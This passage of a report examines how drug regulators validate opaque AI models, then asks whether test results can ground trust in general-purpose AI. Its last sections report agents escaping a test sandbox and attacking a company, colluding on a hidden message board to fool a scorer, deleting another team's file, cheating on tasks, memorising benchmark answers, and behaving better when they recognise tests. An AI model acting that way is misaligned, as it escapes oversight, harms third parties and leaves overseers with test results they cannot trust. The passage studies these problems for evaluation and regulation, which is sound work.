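Pathologists rated the overlays useful or very useful in only 35% to 44% of cases, and were neutral in most of the rest. The EMA reviewed the training data and the networks' design and found both satisfactory, but did not ask for an explanation of how the networks reached individual grades. Its decision therefore relied largely on the comparison with the panel and little on explanations of the grades.

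Knowledge of the disease mattered in a different way for AIM-NASH, which reports its results on the four-feature scale that regulators already accepted. PathAI therefore did not have to show that a new measurement was meaningful. The company had once sought a more ambitious role for the model. Its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to the FDA described the model's scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint", a measurement that stands in for how patients fare, but both agencies qualified the model as an aid to a pathologist instead.

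### A locked model

The EMA's qualification covers phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH, where a single central pathologist may use AIM-NASH to enrol patients and judge the results. It excludes using the tool to establish, as a trial's final outcome, that a patient has developed cirrhosis. PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients, although the EMA headlined its announcement *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease*.

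The qualification covers only the locked version of the model, which no longer learns from new slides. PathAI may still fix faults, and by the time of the opinion it had made three changes that it classed as low-risk. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. For Simcyp it described how a later version might comply, but it did not do so for AIM-NASH. A drug company that uses AIM-NASH must therefore document every change to the tool in its own application, including small ones that may add up, and a major change may require qualifying the tool again. The FDA's route looks simpler, since PathAI reports that companies there need not resubmit information about the tool.

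The slides can change even though the model is locked. Laboratories buy new scanners and stains, and new drugs may alter the liver in ways that the training biopsies did not include, so the model's accuracy can fall. Developers usually respond by retraining the model, but PathAI could lose the qualification if it did so. The EMA wrote that this problem "has not yet been satisfactorily resolved", and for now it asks drug companies to report the tool's performance with each application.

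## Rules for AI models in drug applications and drug factories

AIM-NASH went through qualification because many companies may want to use it. Most AI models reach a regulator inside one company's application. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a way to test these models. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers any AI model whose output bears on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing. It does not cover models that companies use to discover drugs or draft documents.

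The proposal still appears to be a draft. The US health department's guidance database listed the FDA text as a draft in late July 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. M15, which the FDA published in draft at about the same time as the proposal, became final in June. Even a final version of the proposal would contain only recommendations.

### The seven steps

1. Define the question of interest.
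2. Define the context of use.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40, the engineering standard that also shaped M15. Influence, consequence and risk mean much the same as in M15, and the company rates the consequence as if no model were involved.

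Step 4 involves most of the work. Here the FDA distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to set the model's weights, tuning data to choose between versions, and test data to measure how well the finished model performs. The test data should be independent of the other two sets, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. The company also explains how it labelled the data, why they represent the patients concerned and what it did to prevent overfitting. It reports every performance figure with a confidence interval and describes how it estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. If a person works with the model, the company tests the two together, as PathAI did.

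The FDA may ask for very little of this when the risk is low, and for all of it and more when the risk is high. It sets no pass marks, so a company has to propose its own and should discuss them with the agency before testing.

### Sending trial participants home

One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical drug with a side effect that can kill. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those participants home after the dose.

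The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay. In the context of use, that decision depends on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could have the reaction far from help. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high. It ends the example there, because the right tests depend on the case. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the other four steps might go.

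Suppose 1,000 people have taken the drug in three trials, and 40 had the reaction. The company trains and tunes its model on two of the trials, with 700 people and 28 reactions. It keeps the third, with 300 people and 12 reactions, for the test. The company promises in its plan to show that fewer than 0.5% of the people the model would send home have the reaction.

The model labels 180 of the 300 people as low risk, and all 12 reactions occurred among the other 120. But by the statistical rule mentioned earlier, the true rate among low-risk people could be as high as about 3 in 180, or 1.7%. If the next trial sends 600 low-risk people home, up to ten of them could have the reaction there, so the company has not shown what it promised. It also has to report that it dropped 15 people with missing laboratory values, a step the plan did not mention, because the next trial will include people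 like them.

In step 7 the FDA lists five ways forward when a model falls short:

| FDA's option | What it could mean for this drug |
|---|---|
| Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence | A doctor also checks a blood test four hours after the dose, and anyone with an abnormal result stays. |
| Test more rigorously, or develop the model with more data | The company tests the model on a trial of 1,000 people. If the model labels 600 as low risk and none has the reaction, the upper limit falls to 0.5%. |
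| Add controls that reduce the risk | People who go home wear a monitor and stay within 15 minutes of the hospital. |
| Change the modelling approach | A simple rule based on one laboratory value replaces the model, if that value accounts for most of the risk. |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Everyone stays for 12 hours, and the model decides only who stays for the other 12. |

Three of these options leave the model unchanged and reduce the harm from its mistakes, but they need their own evidence. The blood test helps only if it catches reactions that the model misses. If the model already uses similar measurements, the two may make the same mistakes, as the impurity programs did. Shortening the stay is safe only if most reactions start early, which the company can check in its old trials.

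None of the five options involves explaining why the model classifies someone as low risk. The FDA acknowledges that people may struggle to understand how AI models reach their conclusions, but it responds by asking for "methodological transparency", a detailed account of how the company built the model. A company could provide that account even for a network that nobody can interpret. In M15, ICH at least asks for consistency with known pharmacology "when relevant", but the FDA's draft for AI models has no equivalent.

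Knowing the mechanism would still help a lot in this example. With deuruxolitinib, the FDA knew which enzyme mattered, so it could require a gene test to find the patients at risk. If biologists could also trace the invented drug's reaction to a gene, the company would have a better reason than 180 uneventful cases to send other people home.

### Watching a model after approval

In the FDA's other example, an AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high because a wrong fill could lead to a wrong dose. It rates the AI system's influence as low because staff also measure a sample from each batch, and it rates the overall risk as medium.

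The low rating seems too lenient. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and staff measure 20 vials, they have about a 2% chance of finding a bad one. Sampling shows whether the filling machine has drifted, but only the camera is likely to catch the occasional underfilled vial.

Models in factories run for years, and their accuracy can decline as the inputs change. The FDA wants companies to keep measuring performance, at intervals that depend on the risk, and to decide in advance what would trigger a new test. A company must report a change that affects how the model performs, but it can agree with the FDA beforehand that certain changes need no new submission. The agency also allows models that adapt without human intervention, provided the company expects such changes and evaluates them. This is much more flexible than the EMA's treatment of AIM-NASH, which could lose its qualification if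 PathAI retrained it.

### Annex 22

The EU's draft rules for factories are stricter. The European Commission wrote *Annex 22* with PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates, and consulted on it from July to October 2025. It would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). According to the industry federation IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), such annexes count as regulation and not just guidance, and other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S.

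The draft applies to "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The drafters exclude three kinds of model from them:

- Models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications".
- The same goes for models that, given identical inputs, "might not provide identical outputs".
- Generative AI and large language models are ruled out by name. In other uses, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable.

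The fill-level camera would almost certainly count as critical, so it could not keep learning while in use. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that the draft does not define "direct impact" and that risk has more than two levels. It suggested a graded scheme like the FDA's.

Identical outputs are a poor measure of safety. A system that passed every vial would be perfectly repeatable. Setting a language model to always choose the most likely next word makes it nearly repeatable without giving it any more information. The tuberculosis simulator's results vary between runs, but averaging many runs solves that problem. Repeatability does help inspectors investigate a bad batch, because they can rerun the decision that released it.

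The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must first measure how well its staff do the job. If the company splits its test data off from a common pool, the employees who develop the model must never have had access to that test data. Where a person makes the final decision, the company may test the model less, but must then monitor that person's consistency as it would for any other manual process.

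### Which inputs drove the decision

The draft is most specific about explaining a model's decisions. When a company tests a model for a critical use, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, and someone should review those features before approving the results. The draft suggests heat maps and two techniques called SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on cases similar to the one being explained.

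For example, suppose a camera system scores vials for cracks, and the average score is 0.10. One vial scores 0.90. Based only on the dark line on its glass, the score would be 0.50. Based only on its position at the edge of the tray, the score would be 0.30. The line adds 0.40 if it is counted first and 0.60 if it is counted second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.50. The position adds 0.20 or 0.40, so it gets 0.30. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the vial's score and the average score.

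A reviewer would accept the line as a reason to reject a vial, but not the vial's position in the tray. Perhaps most of the cracked vials in the training images were at the edge. If the test images came from the same trays, the system could still pass the accuracy test, and the review of features might be the only check to catch the fault.

The same review can miss a model's errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of incidents in its factories. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". When the company used it at a packaging site, where those words were missing, it rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating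 because it looked plausible, and the company noticed the problem only when it compared several months of results by site.

If reviewers had seen during testing that the word "sterile" raised the ratings, they would probably have found it sensible, since contamination is a serious danger at such a site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the lesson is credible. Other parts of the draft would have helped more. The drafters want companies to divide the inputs into subgroups, such as sites, include every subgroup in the test data, and monitor whether new inputs still resemble the tested ones.

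### Second thoughts about the ban

The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. In February, the EMA (2026) expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give the expected date as early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft in early November.

The drafters may drop these exclusions. ISPE and other industry groups asked regulators to allow adaptive and generative models in critical uses if companies justify them and keep them under control. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its effect on quality and patients instead of by whether it is deterministic.

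The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. On its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how well "guardrails" can catch a generative model's errors, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to such models whatever the safeguards. It invited academics as well as industry, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations, including ISPE, which had already asked for the ban to be removed.

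Lifting the ban might change little on its own. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that language models also clash with other requirements in the draft. Nobody outside the developer knows everything in a language model's training text, so a drug company cannot prove that its test cases were new to the model. The reasons a model gives for an answer are produced afterwards and may not be the real ones. The drafters suggest that a model report low-confidence results as undecided, but a language model's probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so they are a poor guide to when it should do this. If the EMA wants to admit these models, it will have to rewrite those sections as well.

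### How much explanation to demand

The FDA and EMA agreed on a common text in January 2026. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists ten short principles, including a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, documented data and regular monitoring. Interpretability appears in two of them. Developers should build models while "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance", and should give users and patients plain information that covers interpretability or explainability. The agencies do not define either term or explain what to do when a more accurate model is harder to interpret.

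| Text | Status | What it asks about interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Draft, nonbinding | A description of the model and how the company built it. No explanation of single outputs. |
| EU draft Annex 22, July 2025 | Draft, final text due in early 2027 | A record of the features behind each decision during testing, and a review of them before approval. |
| FDA–EMA principles, January 2026 | Published | Consider it during development, and inform users about it. |

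Even Annex 22 requires features to be recorded only during testing, not for each vial in daily production. The EMA aims to complete its guidance on AI in clinical trials in 2027.

Part of the disagreement is about words. IFPMA uses "explainability" for knowing why a system made a decision and "interpretability" for knowing what its output means in context, and argues that interpretability "might be sufficient" in factories. By that definition, a pathologist who knows what fibrosis stage 3 means can interpret AIM-NASH, even if nobody can say why it gave that result. This requirement is very weak because almost any useful output meets it. For medical devices, the UK regulator, the MHRA, cites a stricter standard in its *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, where explainability means presenting the important factors behind a decision, with their weights where possible, in a way that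 people can understand. The EMA and FDA planned to publish a glossary of about 50 terms in the last quarter of 2026, which may settle some of the disagreement.

Industry has reasonable arguments against demanding more. Factories already check their products in other ways, and IFPMA notes that regulators sometimes hold software to a higher standard than people. Human inspectors cannot explain how their brains reached the decision to reject a vial, and companies qualify them by testing them. ISPE wants regulators to specify what they expect and let companies choose the method, because named techniques go out of date. But its line-by-line comments propose no change to the section on explainability, although that section names SHAP and LIME, so the engineers may not find the demand very burdensome.

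The case for requiring an explanation as well as testing is strongest where testing is weakest. A company can test a fill-level camera on 100,000 vials, but it may have only 12 reactions on which to test a model used to decide who can go home. An explanation also helps when a model fails. When the itraconazole trial contradicted the first model of deuruxolitinib, the company could see which number was wrong and correct it. When a neural network fails a test, its developers have no such number to correct and can only retrain it and test again. IFPMA itself warns that people come to accept a machine's answers without checking them, and reviewers have little to check if they can't see the reasons for an answer.

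But current techniques supply much less than a PBPK model. SHAP can show that tray position raised a score, but not whether the model will work on a different production line. Feature review is a sensible extra check for high-risk models, particularly when the test data resemble the training data, and it takes little work compared with collecting new data. Still, it would be a mistake to let a company test less because the features look right. The packaging site, for example, needed its own test even though relying on the word "sterile" seemed sensible.

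## Whether the same grounds for trust exist for general-purpose AI

The tools that regulators have accepted so far each answer one kind of question. General-purpose AI, such as the large learned models behind chatbots, responds to whatever its users type. Many of these models also work as agents, which run code, browse the web or send email on a user's behalf. The record of drug regulation seems to support an argument for trusting them:

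1. Drug regulators accepted models that they could not fully inspect.
2. They did so because the models had performed well in tests of a bounded use.
3. Developers can test general-purpose AI in the same way.
4. People can therefore trust it on the same grounds, although nobody can fully inspect it.

The claims about regulators are partly true. The claim about testing has the most serious problems.

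### How much regulators left uninspected

Few of the accepted models were opaque in the way a chatbot is. Secrecy and size made PBPK and QSP models harder to review, but reviewers could still examine many of the parts they doubted. An FDA reviewer ran ibrutinib's model with drugs the company had not tried, and others had Genzyme correct faults in its scripts. The closest precedents for a chatbot are AIM-NASH and the statistical programs that predict mutations. Regulators accepted these even though nobody can check their learned weights against a laboratory measurement. But their outputs are narrower than a chatbot's, since AIM-NASH produces four grades on an established scale and the mutation programs produce a yes or a no.

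In each of these cases, acceptance also depended on something that limited the damage from a wrong answer, so the cases don't show that good test results are enough. The impurity programs miss many mutagens, which regulators tolerate partly because most impurities occur in tiny amounts. Pathologists work alongside AIM-NASH, doctors could avoid combining ibrutinib with a risky drug, and supervised human trials followed the diabetes simulator.

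### Accuracy or explanation

Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether opaque software needs an explanation before it may influence treatment.

Those who think trust doesn't require an explanation point out that doctors use many treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Deuruxolitinib's first PBPK model is a smaller example.

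The review *To explain or not to explain?* adds that doctors may care more about whether a tool works than how it works. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make a wrong prediction harder to recognise.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models that people can read from the start, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. A separate explanation of an opaque model is always an approximation, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model. If a simple set of rules matches an opaque model's decisions for 95% of patients, then for one patient in 20 it gives reasons for a decision that the model did not make.

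More recent work on medical images supports part of this. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that after-the-fact explanations can be unstable, can be inconsistent across techniques, and may not reflect what the model computed. These findings are a good reason not to treat heat maps as proof of how a model reached its result, but a weaker reason to give up opaque models, because an equally accurate interpretable model may not exist.

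Both sides cite a neural network that was trained to predict deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The prediction was correct for the hospitals in the data, because they sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. Supporters of readable models say that doctors would have removed the rule that asthma lowers risk if they could have seen it. Their opponents say that the model was right and the mistake would have been using it for a different question. A precise context of use would have prevented the mistake, but people are more likely to notice such a problem if they can see the rule.

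A 2025 review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

Even people who defend opaque tools do not defend general-purpose ones. They argue that a regulator should limit each system to particular tasks, test it on those tasks against the alternatives, and discourage other uses. The EMA did roughly this with AIM-NASH, but it is hard to do with a chatbot.

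### One question or any question

The Simcyp opinion covers average interactions for six groups of enzymes in healthy adults, so 220 trials could provide a good deal of evidence about that use. There is no comparable list of the questions that people will ask a chatbot.

Running more tests gives only limited assurance. Suppose a developer asks a model 3,000 medical questions and finds no dangerous answers. By the statistical rule used earlier for the virtual diabetics, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 0.1%. If people ask the model a million such questions a day, up to 1,000 of its answers could be dangerous. The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask, which a developer can't obtain before release.

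A great many tests are already available. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has run 19 competitions since September 2024 in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. These competitions are very good at finding weaknesses, but they can't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because most ordinary users aren't trying to cause failures.

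A company can instead narrow the use, for example by having a language model only sort reports of side effects into categories and comparing the results with those of trained staff. The FDA's seven steps would then apply without much difficulty. But success at sorting would give little reason to trust the same model's advice on doses.

Agents are harder to confine than PBPK models because they can take actions themselves. A PBPK model used outside its scope can at worst produce a wrong number, and a person still has to act on it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the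 test's automatic scorer.

### Answers in the training data

Certara kept track of which trial its modellers had used for each adjusted number in Simcyp, so it could remove those trials from the test set. Developers of language models can't do this reliably, because they train on so much public text that nobody can list every passage that gives away the answer to a test.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows the result. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code as it was before humans repaired it, and automatic checks determine whether the model's repair works. Because the projects are public, so are the human repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test,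 which it had helped to create.

OpenAI had told one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human repair, or exact wording from the problem description, for some problems. Given little more than one problem's identification number, Google's model recalled the corrected line of code. In another case, an OpenAI model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the checks required but the problem description omitted. The setting appeared only in the software's later release notes.

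The checks were faulty too. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these faults made the checks reject correct repairs. If no model can solve those 82 without having memorized the answers, the highest possible score without memorization is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. As scores approach that ceiling, differences between them increasingly reflect how much each model has memorized.

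OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of such leaks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of the rise is probably real progress, but the pass rate alone can't show how much came from exposure to the test.

The obvious remedy is to keep test questions secret. Gray Swan does so for this reason, and Japan's institute similarly tested impurity programs on confidential results. But secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for faulty checks like those OpenAI found.

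It also can't stop an agent from finding the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a broader problem. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. A model that passes may therefore lack the skill being tested, so its result can't justify relying on that skill. Simcyp, by contrast, could pass a trial only by predicting the right ratio.

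### From one version to the next

Simcyp's average predictions were nearly the same across six yearly versions, as expected, since its equations for inhibition had hardly changed. A new language model may differ from the old one in training data, size and the way its developer rewarded it.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, meets the letter of the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios, as published in December 2026 by Gray Swan or reported by Faisal:

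| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |

The newer models cheat less, but nobody could have used the result for Claude Opus 5 to predict the one for Opus 5.5, and a developer's next model could be worse. The Google models are also not successive versions of a single product, so part of the spread in their results reflects differences between products. The figures for single models are uncertain as well, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

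A different test can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both benchmarks are meant to measure cheating, but only one showed a difference between these models. By contrast, the AUC ratio is the same quantity in every trial, so results from different laboratories can go into one analysis.

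A company could freeze one version of a model, as PathAI did with AIM-NASH, and rely only on tests of that version. This works as long as the developer keeps that version available. The company has to repeat the tests whenever it moves to a newer model.

### Tests that a model recognises

Drug modelling also has problems with leaked data and changing versions, though milder ones. But an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Drug modelling has no equivalent of this problem, because a liver enzyme breaks down a drug in the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial.

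Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". To measure it, they show a model records of conversations of both kinds and ask which are tests. They score the answers with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study with 1,000 records from 61 sources, in which nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on records of agents at work.

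Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to recognize a test) to nearly the American level in a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, produced reasoning that described its scenario as probably fictional.

A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. Researchers therefore need to distinguish between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends.

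The clearest sign of a model acting on the knowledge that it is being tested comes from peralice's experiment. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in one of the two conditions the instructions also stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
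| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model's behavior hardly changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The table covers only one task.

OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In each test, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and whether its behavior improved or worsened depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gaps were largest for the models that most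 often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen's result is reassuring about those six models, since they behaved better with real users than in the tests. But it also means the tests were inaccurate, and an inaccurate test is a poor basis for a decision whether it makes a model look better or worse than it is.

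A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's results for two successive Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards whether the exchange had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

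A small calculation shows how this could distort a comparison between versions. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of the tests that it does not recognise and 7% of those that it does. These are the Fable 5.2 rates, borrowed for illustration. If the model recognises a share r of the tests, then

measured cheating rate = r × 7% + (1 − r) × 34%

With the recognition rates of the two Opus models, this gives a measured cheating rate of 30.6% when r is 12.5% and 21.7% when r is 45.5%. Measured cheating falls by more than a quarter, although the model's behavior with real users hasn't changed. Nobody has shown that this effect explains any of Gray Swan's figures, but the figures alone can't rule it out.

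Carmakers have exploited this weakness in testing. Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them, which researchers exposed by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A language model could also behave differently in tests, even without deliberate deceit. It may have learned from text about AI safety how models behave in tests, or it may respond to the tidy, artificial wording of test questions. In either case, the test results would misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use.

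A developer can compare test results with real use, as the carmakers' critics did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. If the gap were stable, a reviewer could correct for it, much as the EMA's analysis corrects for Simcyp's bias. But it may change with each version, and the two studies above disagree on its direction. Comparing tests with real use should work for behaviour common enough to count in ordinary use, but it can't work for the rare disasters that people worry about most, because developers have no real cases of them.

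This problem comes from a model's general knowledge of the world, and opacity makes it harder to find. AIM-NASH is also opaque, but it doesn't have the problem because it learned only from images of liver tissue, so it can't recognize a trial and react to it.

### What a mechanism would add

Knowledge of the mechanism, unlike test scores alone, justified PBPK modellers in predicting beyond their data and let them identify which trial would expose a mistake. Ibrutinib's developers, for example, used the ketoconazole trial to predict the effects of weaker inhibitors, and the itraconazole trial exposed a mistake for deuruxolitinib.

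Interpretability research looks for something similar inside neural networks. One common tool is the probe. To build one that detects tests, researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes test questions and real ones, then fit a simple formula that separates the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a probe could separate them in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models' internal activity therefore differs between tests and real use, whether or not that difference appears in what they write.

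The probe is useful but limited. At an AUROC of 0.7, it scores a real conversation as more test-like than a test about three times in ten. A probe can show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. This probe may even be responding to differences in style between the two sets of questions.

Steering gives better evidence because researchers change the model's internal activity directly and observe what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments in which steering a model's representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. This is the closest AI equivalent to giving volunteers itraconazole, because researchers block one part of the system and measure the result.

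Pharmacologists know how selective itraconazole is because they have measured its effect on many drugs. Nobody has a comparable record for steering, so a change in a model's behaviour could come from disturbing something other than the intended target. The trials of seladelpar with transporter inhibitors had the same weakness.

Interpretability can therefore already help developers choose the next test. A developer could suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and run the safety tests again. If the model then behaves worse, the original scores overstated its safety. But interpretability can't yet justify extrapolation. In a drug interaction, the fraction of the drug cleared by the inhibited pathway (fm) limits how far even the strongest inhibitor can raise exposure. No known quantity inside a language model similarly limits how often an agent will cheat in a situation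 nobody has tested.

Some developers and outside testers also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, which requires no access to its internal activity. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening.

### Licensing AI as the FDA licenses drugs

Some people want governments to approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Witnesses at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 set out the main positions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

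The FDA's system is attractive because a company has to produce the evidence before it can sell a drug. The agency sees the underlying data and can rerun the analysis. AI developers also produce most of the safety data on their models, but the public can seldom check it. Even independent testers may have an interest in the result. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

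Critics object that licensing would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, including Altman's own. This is a fair warning about how to design a licence, but it also applies to drug approval, which few people would abolish.

A harder objection to answer is that AI models may change faster than regulators can review them. The FDA's standard target is to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, while the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. A developer might replace a model before a regulator had approved it. Supporters of approval can reply that a great enough risk justifies the delay. The regulator would still need tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and the evidence on test recognition suggests that such tests are unreliable.

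It is also unclear what the licence would certify. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, after trials in patients who have it. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, and much of what the trials found about safety still applies, because a drug's side effects depend largely on the drug, the dose and the patient. The harm that an agent can do depends on the task and on what it has access to, so this kind of prescribing is a weaker precedent for general-purpose approval than it may seem. An agent that is harmless when it summarises articles could do harm if it had access to a hospital's prescribing system.

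Montgomery's approach therefore fits the record of drug models better. A regulator could judge an AI system in one context of use, together with the other evidence and the safeguards around it, as ICH M15 does for drug models. A safeguard, such as a limit on the drugs an agent may order, is also easier to test than the agent's behaviour.

However, rules on uses would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking part in a test and no customer was using them. Drug regulation covers testing too, since a company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show how they will contain their most capable agents before testing them.
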